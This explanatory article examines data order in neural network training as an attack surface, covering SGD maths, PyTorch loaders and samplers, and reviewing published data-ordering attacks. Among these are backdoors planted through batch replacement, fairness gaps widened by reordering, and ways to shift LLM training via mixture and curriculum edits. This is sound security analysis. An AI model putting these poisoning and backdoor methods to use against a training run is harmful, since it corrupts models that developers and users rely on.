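# Who controls the order of training data: shuffling, data loaders and distributed samplers as attack surfaces

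## How training examples get their order, and who handles it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these values using examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. The network processes the examples in groups, and its parameters change slightly after each group. Each change builds on the previous one, so the same examples in a different order generally produce a different network. Data order means the sequence in which training examples reach the network, including which examples share a group.

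Most developers want this order to be random and do not care which random order they get until they compare two runs. In *Zephon*, Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) present a data-loading system from the company DatologyAI and treat a stable order as a requirement of correctness, because changing the order shifts the training loss, and engineers can mistake that shift for the effect of whatever they meant to test. Order also matters for security. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) and later *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested hostile orders on small models and lowered their accuracy. Those results do not settle what a hostile order could do to a large language model, but in a large run the data order passes through many pieces of software, often maintained by different people.

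### Stochastic gradient descent

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A loss function gives a number for how wrong the model's output is on an example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would take far too long on a large dataset. SGD therefore uses a small group of examples, the batch, and averages their gradients. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write the step as

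$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k}\nabla f_i(w_k)$$

$w_k$ stands for the parameters before step $k$, $S_k$ for the batch, $|S_k|$ for the number of examples in it, and $\nabla f_i(w_k)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The positive learning rate $\alpha_k$ sets the length of the step. Each use of the formula is one update, and an epoch is one pass through the training set.

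Data order enters through the symbol $S_k$, and the formula leaves open where $S_k$ comes from. The theory fills the gap with chance. Suppose that the training set consists of $N$ batches of equal size and that each has the same probability, $1/N$, of coming next. Write $L_i$ for the average loss on batch $i$ and $L$ for the average loss on the whole set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_i(w)] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\nabla L_i(w) = \nabla L(w)$$

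A random batch's gradient equals the full gradient on average. A single batch may be far off, but random errors tend to cancel over many updates. If someone chooses the batches, the probabilities are no longer $1/N$, so the equality no longer follows.

A toy model with one parameter shows how order affects training. Let $w$ start at 0, let the learning rate be 0.5, and take two examples with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$. Their initial gradients are −1 and +1, which average to zero, so a batch containing both leaves $w$ at 0, where the average loss is lowest. Now suppose each example has its own batch. If the example whose loss is lowest at +1 goes first, $w$ moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the reverse order, it ends at +0.25. Each example is used once in all three cases, but when they are used separately, the later one has the larger effect. With a learning rate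 of 0.01, $w$ would end only 0.0001 from zero in either order, because the displacement here is the square of the learning rate.

The textbook training method draws each example from the whole training set, so one example may come up twice before another comes up at all. Training software more often shuffles the set, works through the shuffled list, and shuffles again for the next epoch. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal note that their analysis covers shuffled sampling only until the set runs out. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, proved that reshuffling every epoch has a worst-case guarantee at least as good as that of independent draws, for any reasonable learning rate and any number of epochs.

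The proof covers smooth, convex (roughly bowl-shaped) losses, but neural network losses are not convex. It also requires every permutation of the examples to be equally likely. Because the guarantee is about the average over all permutations, it does not protect against an order that somebody has picked. Yet Shumailov and colleagues observe that developers rarely test or enforce the randomness that SGD relies on.

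### From storage to the GPU

Engineers first set the data mixture, the proportions in which a language model's training examples are drawn from sources such as web text, code and mathematics. The mixture determines how much web text the model gets and so, indirectly, the chance that any given web page appears. It can be fixed in files before training or applied by code during training. For *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget language model, the preparation software froze the versions of the sources, the mixture weights and the random seeds, then wrote fixed files that the training program read from start to finish. A seed is the number from which a pseudo-random generator computes its whole output, so it determines the whole shuffle. Zephon mixes the data during training. One component issues lists of pointers to examples, and each list contains the sources in proportion to their weights, which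 can change between lists.

A packaging tool then writes the recipe into shards, files that each hold a contiguous part of the dataset. The *Qwen-Audio-VAE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes packing audio clips into archive files and keeping an index of each clip's position, duration, sample rate and identifier. Packaging fixes each example's address and neighbours. The neighbours matter a good deal if the loader reads each shard from beginning to end, but hardly at all if it can jump to any address.

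The sampler decides which example comes next. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training neural networks, runs it in the main process of the training program. According to *torch.utils.data* (2025), PyTorch's documentation of its loading tools, the sampler produces index numbers, which the loader groups into batches. Shuffling is off by default, and a user can supply a custom sampler that yields any sequence. A dataset that arrives as a stream has no index numbers and therefore no sampler of this kind, so the code that produces the stream sets the order.

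Loader workers are helper processes that receive the index numbers, read the examples from storage and transform them. For text, this often includes tokenization, which cuts the text into the word fragments that the model reads, and packing, which joins short documents to fill a sequence of fixed length. A recipe may end up in the same sequence as part of a court judgment. Böther and colleagues point out that a packing program's next output depends on the pieces it already holds, and therefore on everything that came before. In such a pipeline, changing the number of workers may seem to affect only speed, but it can silently change the data order.

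Finished batches wait in a prefetch queue so that the GPU does not sit idle. By default, PyTorch prefetches two batches per worker, or sixteen with eight workers. Some workers finish sooner than others, but by default the loader still returns batches in the sampler's order. Setting `in_order` to `False` lets the loader return batches as they become ready. According to PyTorch's documentation, this can harm reproducibility and skew the data that reach the model when the dataset is imbalanced.

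Distributed training splits the work among ranks, which are worker processes usually tied to one GPU each. PyTorch's distributed sampler gives each rank its own subset of the indices, and the training framework combines the gradients from all ranks before each update. The global batch is all the examples the ranks process for that update. In one test of Zephon, the local batch was 7 sequences and the global batch was 448, which corresponds to 64 ranks if each computes one local batch per update.

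The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report treats packing as part of preparing the pretraining data, and data loading as part of running the model efficiently. Large runs often stop and restart. Böther and colleagues note that every checkpoint, the saved training state from which a run resumes, should therefore include the loader's state.

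### Order, frequency and content

Someone who interferes along this path can gain control over the order of the examples, how often each one appears, or what they contain. An experiment that uses one of these kinds of control is weak evidence about the others.

In an order-only attack, the attacker leaves every example unaltered and shows it to the model as often as intended, but chooses the sequence or grouping. Shumailov and colleagues describe two such methods, reordering whole batches and reshuffling individual examples. They distinguish these from batch replacement, in which every example is still genuine but some repeat and others are left out. Batch replacement involves control over how often examples appear, and it gives an attacker much more freedom in composing a batch.

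How often each example appears is also an ordinary setting. PyTorch's weighted sampler draws examples according to weights the user supplies. In the documentation's illustration, five draws from a set of six examples return one example three times and leave three out. Order can also affect frequency. If training stops before the end of an epoch, whoever set the order also determined which examples the model never saw.

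Security research has studied power over content the longest. One such attack is data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The aim may be to reduce accuracy in general or to produce a particular wrong answer to a particular kind of input.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, an attacker adds a red pixel above every tank in a set of training images, so the model later classifies other objects under a red pixel as tanks.

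Comparing the files with a trusted copy reveals altered content, and counting how often each example appeared reveals repetition and omission, but neither check detects an attack that changes only the order of the examples.

### Who handles the steps

Shumailov and colleagues list places where an attacker could insert code that changes the order: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager, and the part of the training pipeline that fetches data in advance. They add that for large models, different parties may control these components. The table lists the main parties and what each could change with its usual access. Inclusion does not imply that a party has misused that access.

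| Party | What the party handles | What the party could change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset publisher | The examples and their arrangement in the published shards | Content; frequency, through duplicates; order, if the loader reads the shards in sequence |
| Library maintainer | Code for samplers, workers and queues | Order, frequency and content in any run that installs an altered version |
| Engineer | Mixture weights, seeds, sampler settings, batch size, the loader code itself | Order, frequency and content |
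| Storage or cloud operator | The machines that hold the shards and return the data | Content; frequency and order, if the operator answers a request with a different example |
| Outside worker, such as a volunteer who lends a computer | A share of the training computation | Which examples the worker really uses for that share, and in what form |
| AI coding agent | Loader code and configuration files that an engineer lets the agent edit | Whatever the agent's permissions allow |

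A hostile change by an engineer can be hard to spot because changing the mixture, the seed or the batch size is part of the job. The same is true of a coding agent's changes, and the engineer may not have read every line the agent wrote. A cloud operator may have more access than the table suggests. Böther and colleagues report that mainstream training frameworks run the data loader on the training machines, so an operator with full access to those machines could reach the sampler and the queue as well as the stored files.

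Storage operators can also affect order in less obvious ways. An operator could swap two examples by returning example 42 when the sampler requests 17, and 17 when it requests 42. Each example would still appear once, unaltered, and a log of the sampler's requests would show the intended order. If the engineers have switched off `in_order`, an operator could also push certain batches back in the queue by slowing their reads, without touching any data. Both cases follow from how loaders work, and neither is a documented attack.

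Someone can predict the order of training examples without being able to control it. Anyone who has the loader code, its settings, the list of examples and the seed can compute an ordinary pseudo-random shuffle in advance and say which batch will contain the bread recipe. Some systems rely on knowing the order ahead of time. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes storage machines at ByteDance that read the order in advance to prepare the coming examples. Reading the order does not let a machine or its operator move the recipe to another batch.

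Predicting the order of training examples becomes useful when an attacker also has some other power. For example, a dataset publisher who knows the order and can alter a few examples could alter those due near the end of training. Controlling the order does not require accurate prediction, since an operator who delays reads may change the order without knowing the exact sequence that will result. Prediction and control therefore need different defences. Keeping the seed secret makes prediction harder for outsiders, but it does not prevent the engineer who picks the seed from controlling the order.

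## What a hostile order can do to a model

Someone who controls the data order can change the trained model only as much as training is sensitive to order. We can use calculus to measure that sensitivity over a short stretch of training, but the evidence for longer stretches comes from a few experiments on small networks.

### The order-dependent term

Take two batches, A and B. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for their average losses, $\theta$ for the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate. If A comes first, the two updates are

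$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_A(\theta), \qquad \theta'' = \theta' - \eta\nabla L_B(\theta')$$

The second update uses the gradient at $\theta'$, where the first update left the parameters. For a small step, that gradient is close to

$$\nabla L_B(\theta') \approx \nabla L_B(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla^2 L_B(\theta)\,\nabla L_A(\theta)$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 L_B$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, or its curvature, and gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Substituting this into the second update gives

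$$\theta'' \approx \theta - \eta\,[\nabla L_A(\theta) + \nabla L_B(\theta)] + \eta^2\,\nabla^2 L_B(\theta)\,\nabla L_A(\theta)$$

Swapping the batches does not affect the term in $\eta$, because a sum has no order. The last term becomes $\eta^2\,\nabla^2 L_A(\theta)\,\nabla L_B(\theta)$, which generally has a different value. Shumailov and colleagues give the same expansion for an epoch of $N$ batches:

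$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1) + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The double sum has one term for every pair of batches, the curvature of the later batch times the gradient of the earlier one. An attacker who reorders the batches changes which batch in a pair supplies the curvature.

As an example, let $L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_B = \tfrac{3}{2}(\theta+1)^2$, and start at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The initial gradients are −1 and +3, and the curvatures are 1 and 3. If A goes first, $\theta$ moves to 0.1, where B's gradient is 3.3, and ends at −0.23. If B goes first, $\theta$ moves to −0.3, where A's gradient is −1.3, and ends at −0.17. The expansion gives the same results. Its order-independent part is −0.1 × (−1 + 3) = −0.2, and the last term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03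 with A first and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = +0.03 with B first.

The two orders end 0.06 apart after a movement of about 0.2, a gap of 30%. With a learning rate of 0.01, they would end 0.0006 apart after a movement of about 0.02, a gap of only 3%.

The expansion also explains why late batches tend to matter more. If every batch had the same curvature $H$, batch $k$ would contribute $-\eta\,[1-\eta H(N-k)]\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$ to the final parameters, where $N-k$ is the number of batches after it. When the curvature is positive, each later batch undoes a little of what batch $k$ did, so earlier batches lose more of their effect and the last batch loses none.

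The formula is accurate only for short stretches of training or very small steps. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 32 takes 1,563 updates. Over that many updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the terms the formula leaves out can be far larger than those it keeps, so it cannot predict how much an attacker could reduce accuracy in an epoch.

### Repeating a bad order

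In the two-loss example, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = -0.5$, but training in a fixed order at a constant learning rate doesn't reach that minimum, however many epochs it runs. The value of $\theta$ at the end of each epoch settles at about −0.62 if A always comes first and about −0.46 if B does. With a learning rate of 0.01, these values are −0.511 and −0.496, and a rate that falls slowly enough towards zero would bring both runs to −0.5.

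Shumailov and colleagues found similar behaviour when they fitted a straight line to noisy points. With one point per batch and the points sorted by error, the line's two parameters swung around their best values without reaching them. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the swings in one parameter much wider. With four points per batch and only whole batches sorted, the fit converged.

*Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* gave a guarantee for random permutations. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) considers permutations chosen by an adversary, and cites the 2021 attack as its model. The paper covers minimax problems, where training moves one set of parameters to lower the loss and another to raise it. After $K$ epochs, the main part of its error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided that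 $K \geq 10\kappa^2\log K$. The condition number $\kappa$ is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Even a modest $\kappa$ of 10 requires more than 9,000 epochs.

The paper concludes that its analysis supports the claim that the attack reduces accuracy and lengthens training. The bound supports the claim about training time better than the one about accuracy, because an error that shrinks as $1/K^2$ still goes to zero. An adversary in this setting can therefore delay learning but cannot prevent it. Neural network losses generally do not meet the conditions of such proofs, so experiments are needed to determine whether the attack does lasting damage to neural networks.

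*GraB* (2022) describes a way to find permutations that provably beat random reshuffling, and cites earlier work with counterexamples in which random reshuffling does badly. The advantage of a good order depends on the learning rate. In *Learning to Shuffle* (2026), a scheme that combines several ways of rearranging the data trained faster than the other schemes on small datasets at a constant rate, but at very small rates all the schemes were almost indistinguishable. That comparison did not include an order chosen to do harm, but the factor $\eta^2$ applies to harmful orders too, so a small learning rate should also weaken an attack over a given number of updates.

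### Ranking the data by loss

To control the order-dependent term directly, an attacker would have to compute gradients and curvatures for every batch, which is slow. Shumailov and colleagues instead use the loss as a proxy, which is faster to compute. An example that the model gets badly wrong usually has a large gradient, and one it gets right has a gradient near zero.

"Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks" describes two attackers. A white-box attacker can compute the losses of the model under attack. A black-box attacker sees only the data on its way to the model, so it trains a surrogate, a second and usually smaller network, on the same batches and uses the surrogate's losses instead. For CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the surrogate was LeNet-5, a much weaker design from the 1990s. The black-box regrouping attacks still did about as much damage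 as the white-box ones.

During the first epoch, the attack code changes nothing while it copies the data and trains the surrogate. From the second epoch onwards, it scores the stored data and sorts them by loss. Each time the training program requests a batch, the code reads and discards the real next batch and supplies one from its sorted list.

The table shows the four policies for working through the list, applied to eight examples in batches of two. The examples are numbered from the lowest loss (1) to the highest (8).

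| Policy | First batch | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| High to low | 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Oscillating inward | 7, 8 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 1, 2 |

The table shows what the paper calls batch reshuffling. For batch reordering, the code ranks whole batches instead of single examples.

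### Why regrouping does more than reordering

Reshuffling works by regrouping examples into new batches. The paper's full algorithm puts all the individual examples into one sorted list and cuts new batches from it, so examples with similar losses end up in the same batch. The paper describes reshuffling as changing the order of examples inside batches, but taken literally, that would have no effect apart from rounding errors, because the average gradient of a batch does not depend on the order of its examples.

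*Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (2022) considers a related arrangement in which each batch contains a single class. If the classes' average gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, ordinary batches of $\tau$ examples reduce the variance between batches to $\sigma^2/\tau$, but single-class batches leave it at $\sigma^2$. With 32 examples per batch, a single-class batch's gradient therefore typically deviates from the mean by almost six times as much as an ordinary batch's. Sorting by loss should have a similar effect wherever examples with similar losses also have similar gradients.

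Shumailov and colleagues derive a related condition for a simplified case with one parameter, small steps and positive curvature. Let $\mu$ be the mean gradient, $s$ the standard deviation of the gradients, and $m$ and $M$ the lowest and highest curvature. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, sorting them from high to low is sure to raise the expected order-dependent term when

$$\frac{s}{\mu} \geq \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

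$s$ must be at least 0.18 times $\mu$ if the highest curvature is 10% above the lowest, and at least 1.77 times $\mu$ if the highest is twice the lowest. Averaging over a random batch lowers $s$ but not $\mu$, so the condition is harder to meet for an attacker who can only move whole batches.

Regrouping can also do harm through batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each internal value by its mean and spread across the batch. The network's output for a photograph of a cat then depends on which other photographs are in the batch. *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* (2023) therefore gives each permutation its own loss function and treats random reshuffling as training on the average of these functions. An attacker who always supplies sorted batches trains the network on only a few of them.

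*Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* left batch normalisation out of its experiments with single-class batches because of suspected side effects. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation, so it may explain part of the damage in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10. It is unlikely to explain all the damage in that study, because regrouping also harmed the text classifier, which consisted of an embedding layer (which turns words into numbers) followed by three fully connected layers.

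### The accuracy results

Besides CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, and AG News, which contains news items in four categories. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the epoch with the best test loss. The ranges cover the four policies.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering whole batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
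| Regrouping examples ("reshuffling") | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

The regrouping figures for CIFAR-10, with batches of 32 images, understate the damage because they come from the best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still collecting data. In almost every later epoch, the model did about as well as random guessing, which is 10% accuracy on ten classes. The paper offers the same explanation for the other two datasets, but it fits them less well because their training accuracy was at least 94% under every policy, and a network is unlikely to learn a hundred classes that well in a single pass.

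On AG News, three of the policies lowered accuracy by 25 to 34 points, but the inward policy lowered it by only 1.6. For a given ranking, all four policies make the same batches, apart from leftovers, so the gap suggests that the order of the batches matters too. The inward policy ends each epoch on examples with middling losses, while the other three end on the highest or the lowest. This difference may explain the gap, since late batches have more influence, but one run per policy is not enough to establish this.

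The loss of 11 to 12 points from reordering whole batches on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with order. The attack code recorded the batches once, after the loader had randomly cropped and rotated the images, and replayed them for the rest of training. The model therefore saw the same crops in every epoch. Ordinary training draws new crops each time, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. The attacked models reached more than 99% on the training set, against 95.5% without an attack, but did worse on the test set, which is consistent with memorisation.

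When Shumailov and colleagues redrew the batches and the crops in every epoch, reordering did almost nothing, and in some cases accuracy rose. On AG News, which has no crops, reordering changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Redrawing changes the grouping as well as the crops, so the comparison cannot say how much each contributed. The larger losses on CIFAR-100, 22 to 24 points, are open to the same doubt. (The paper's text puts the damage from reordering at no more than 15 points, which does not match its own table.)

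The settings also favoured the attacker. The CIFAR-10 model used Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step based on the recent size of its gradients, with a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times PyTorch's default of 0.001. Shumailov and colleagues tested other settings and concluded that the attacks work well when, among other things, the learning rate is high enough.

### One hostile epoch

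An attacker may have access for only part of a run. In another test on CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues attacked the tenth epoch and left the others in random order. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss in that one epoch cut accuracy at epoch 100 by about 3 points. The worst result came from filling each batch with a single class, which requires no surrogate model. The error bars show the spread between batches within a run, and without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of a 3-point gap is due to chance.

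In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied a more selective effect, on the gap in a model's error rates between women and men. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, to predict from US census data whether a person had a high income. Across 50 runs with different initial parameters but the same data orders, the gap changed in nearly the same way from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 across 50 runs with the same initial parameters but different orders.

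They then trained each of 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs on the same sequence of batches. The models' fairness gaps converged within about an epoch, or 1,070 batches. All the models became fairer if the sequence came from the end of an unusually fair epoch in another run, and less fair if it came from the end of an unusually unfair one.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested orders they had built on purpose, by training 50 finished models for one extra epoch each. The last batches of that epoch contained women with high and low incomes in a fixed ratio, and they moved the surplus examples to the beginning so that the epoch still contained the whole dataset. A ratio of 1:1 reduced the gap about as well as established bias-reduction methods. A ratio of 1:3 widened it while overall accuracy stayed much the same. The gap widened even in models trained with one of two bias-reduction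 methods.

A second research group did this by changing only the order of the training data, at the much lower learning rate of 0.001. A test of overall accuracy could easily miss the manipulation. The attacker needs to know which records belong to women and what their labels are, but does not need a surrogate model.

The two studies' results seem to differ on how long the effect of an order lasts. In the census experiments, fairness depended on the most recent batches regardless of earlier ones, which suggests that an epoch of ordinary shuffling would undo the manipulation. On CIFAR-10, one bad epoch still had an effect 90 epochs later. The higher learning rate may have pushed the image model into a region from which it recovered slowly, whereas the census models had already converged and moved in small steps. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is correct, an attacker who wants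 a subtle change needs access near the end of training, while one who wants to waste computing time can interfere earlier.

### Backdoors through batch replacement

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without altering an image. The attacker computes the gradient that a doctored batch $\hat{X}$, containing images with the trigger and a false label, would produce, and searches for a batch $X$ of genuine images with nearly the same gradient:

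$$\min_{X}\;\big\|\nabla L(\hat{X},\theta)-\nabla L(X,\theta)\big\|$$

Training on $X$ changes the model roughly as training on $\hat{X}$ would have. To find $X$, the code draws 300 random batches and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to that of $\hat{X}$. No selection of genuine images will match well if their gradients vary only along certain directions and the gradient of $\hat{X}$ points elsewhere.

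The experiments used VGG16, another image network, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. One trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole image, and the other was nine white lines at the top. The paper gives the number of hostile batches as 10 in one place and 80 in another, but reports that most models needed only three to five. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The figures after ± are standard deviations across target classes.

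| Training | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Flag, with access to the model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, surrogate only | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| White lines, with access to the model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| White lines, surrogate only | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |
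| Images altered in the usual way | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |

With the flag trigger and access to the model, the attack at batch size 32 was nearly as effective as one that alters images. The white-line trigger worked much less well, and an attacker with only a surrogate model did six to seven percentage points better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 78 and 83%, about the same as without an attack, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

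In a related test, the attacker tried to change the model's answer for one randomly chosen input. ResNet-18 and a smaller relative of VGG16 gave the wrong answer after three to five hostile batches, and VGG16 after about 50. The models also lost up to 10% of their accuracy.

The paper's table describes the backdoor attacks as using "only reordered natural data", but they rely on batch replacement. The search can select any image any number of times, and nothing ensures that the images it skips appear later. An attacker who could change only the order would have to show every remaining image exactly once, and those images might weaken or remove the backdoor. The paper does not test whether a backdoor can survive training on them.

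### The attack on ReLU networks

The second paper about hostile orders, *Let the Neurons Die*, appeared in September 2026. It targets the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, no gradient flows through it, and the unit may stop learning permanently. The attack tries to push units into this state by choosing which examples come first.

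The attacker knows the model and the data and builds the opening sequence one example at a time. For each position, the code tries every unused example in a pool of 5,000. For each candidate, it resets the model, trains it on the sequence so far plus that candidate, and sums the weights in one layer. It then chooses the candidate with the lowest sum. As written, the code needs about 25 million single-example updates to choose 100 examples, though saving the model after each choice would cut this to about half a million. The victim's training used 60,000 examples for five epochs, or 300,000 presentations.

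In the experiment, a fully connected network was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 100 examples in the hostile sequence, test accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for clean training. The table shows how many percentage points lower the attacked models' accuracy was than with clean training.

| Examples placed first | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
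|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 75 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.63 | 0.89 |

Each figure comes from a single run. After five epochs, the 20-example sequence had done more damage than the 50-example one, which suggests that chance accounts for differences of a few tenths of a point. The paper reports no runs that start with 100 random examples, so it is unclear how much of the 0.89 points comes from the choice of examples and how much from ordinary variation between orders. The paper calls the effect modest, and all the attacked models continued to improve.

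In a rough comparison from the same paper, adding 200 artificial images to the 60,000 lowered accuracy to about 86–88% in most cases, even though the victim shuffled the data. The drop was roughly ten times the loss from ordering alone. An attacker who can both add examples and decide when they appear may be able to do more than either experiment shows, because the timing of poisoned examples also matters.

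### Language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an order-only attack on the pretraining or fine-tuning of a language model, or an independent replication of the 2021 experiments. The AG News classifier comes closest to a language model, but it is a small network that only sorts news items into four categories.

*PEARL* (2025) shows that a similar attack can be made on a language model after training. When a prompt contains several worked examples for the model to imitate, a malicious user can worsen the model's answers by reordering the examples. Trying every order succeeded on more than half of the samples in one dataset and more than 80% in another. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so the result demonstrates a trained model's sensitivity to its prompt and is not evidence about the effects of training order.

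The 2021 method would need changes before anyone could try it on a large pretraining run. Its attack code spends a whole epoch collecting data, but a language model often sees most of its text only about once, so the attacker would need to read the stored data beforehand. Training a surrogate with a hundredth of the model's parameters on the same text would take roughly a hundredth of the computation. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, that means about 100 GPUs, which an outsider would struggle to hide. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the effect of the late batches that would otherwise count most.

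An attacker who can only reorder whole batches can do little when each global batch holds several hundred random sequences, because averaging over that many sequences gives the batches similar gradients. Regrouping the sequences into different batches avoids this. Single-class batches did the most damage in the one-epoch test on CIFAR-10, and the closest equivalent for a language model would be batches drawn from one source at a time, such as court judgments followed by recipes. The dataset's source labels would be enough to build that order, so the attacker may not need a surrogate model, but the order's effect on a large model is unknown.

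## Curricula, data mixtures and the timing of examples

Developers of large language models already use source labels to plan the data order. They set the data mixture, decide when it changes, and choose which data the model trains on last. Such a plan is called a curriculum, and it can fit into a few lines of configuration, so one edit can shift billions of tokens to a different point in training.

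### Stages and learning rates

Training a language model has three broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected dataset with more mathematics, code and other targeted material. Post-training then uses example conversations and judgements of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant.

The first two phases may contain several stages with different mixtures. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, had four such stages, according to *MIXTERA* (Böther, Yao and colleagues, 2026). OLMo-2 13B, an openly documented model, was given its high-quality blend only in the last 5.7% of training, according to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025).

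*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives exact token counts for an experimental model with 630 million parameters.

| Stage | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 billion | Filtered web text |
| Mid-training | 20.97 billion | 2.10, 5.24 or 10.01 billion tokens of mathematics, depending on the experiment, and web text for the rest |

The first stage took 95,368 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens per update, so the second took about 10,000. Within the second stage, the developer still has to decide when the mathematics appears. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the fraction of mathematics in the batch at update $t$, $T$ the number of updates in the stage, and $\alpha$ the fraction of mathematics in the stage as a whole. Every schedule must then satisfy

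$$\int_0^T \gamma(t)\,dt = \alpha T$$

The simplest schedule uses web text alone until update $\tau$ and then a fixed fraction $\gamma_{\text{end}}$ of mathematics, which gives

$$\tau = T\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, the model could train only on mathematics for the last 1,000 updates, or on an equal mix of mathematics and web text for the last 2,000. Both schedules contain the same number of tokens from each source.

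The learning rate usually rises for a short warm-up period and then falls. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Under both schedules, data selected for the end of training often coincide with the smallest updates.

### Editing the mixture

Mixtera, the system in Böther and Yao's paper, puts the plan on a central server. The server holds a database of each example's properties, such as its language, licence and source, while the text stays in ordinary files. An engineer sends the server a query that selects the eligible examples and specifies the mixture. The server returns chunks, which are fixed-size lists of pointers like those in Zephon. Client software on the training machines then reads the text the pointers identify.

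The paper's sample query specifies chunks of 1,024 examples, 70% JavaScript and 30% HTML, so each chunk holds about 717 pointers to JavaScript examples and 307 to HTML examples. If someone changed both weights to 0.5, each chunk would hold 512 of each. An engineer can also submit a mixture schedule, which lists mixtures and the training step at which each begins.

Someone who edits the mixture can change how often the model trains on a document, when it does so, or both. Suppose a run of 1 trillion tokens gives a weight of 1% to a source that contains 10 billion tokens, so the model trains on the source once. If an attacker raises the weight to 2%, the model trains on the source twice and loses 10 billion tokens of other text. The attacker could instead set the weight to zero for the first nine tenths of the run and to 10% for the last tenth. The model would still train on each of the source's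 documents once, as in an order-only attack, but all of them would come near the end.

An attacker can also alter the mixture without changing its weights. In Mixtera's best-effort mode, if a chunk needs 100 JavaScript examples and the server finds only 80, it fills the other 20 places from the remaining sources. Anyone who can delete JavaScript files can therefore raise the share of everything else. In strict mode, the server stops producing chunks instead, which the engineers would notice.

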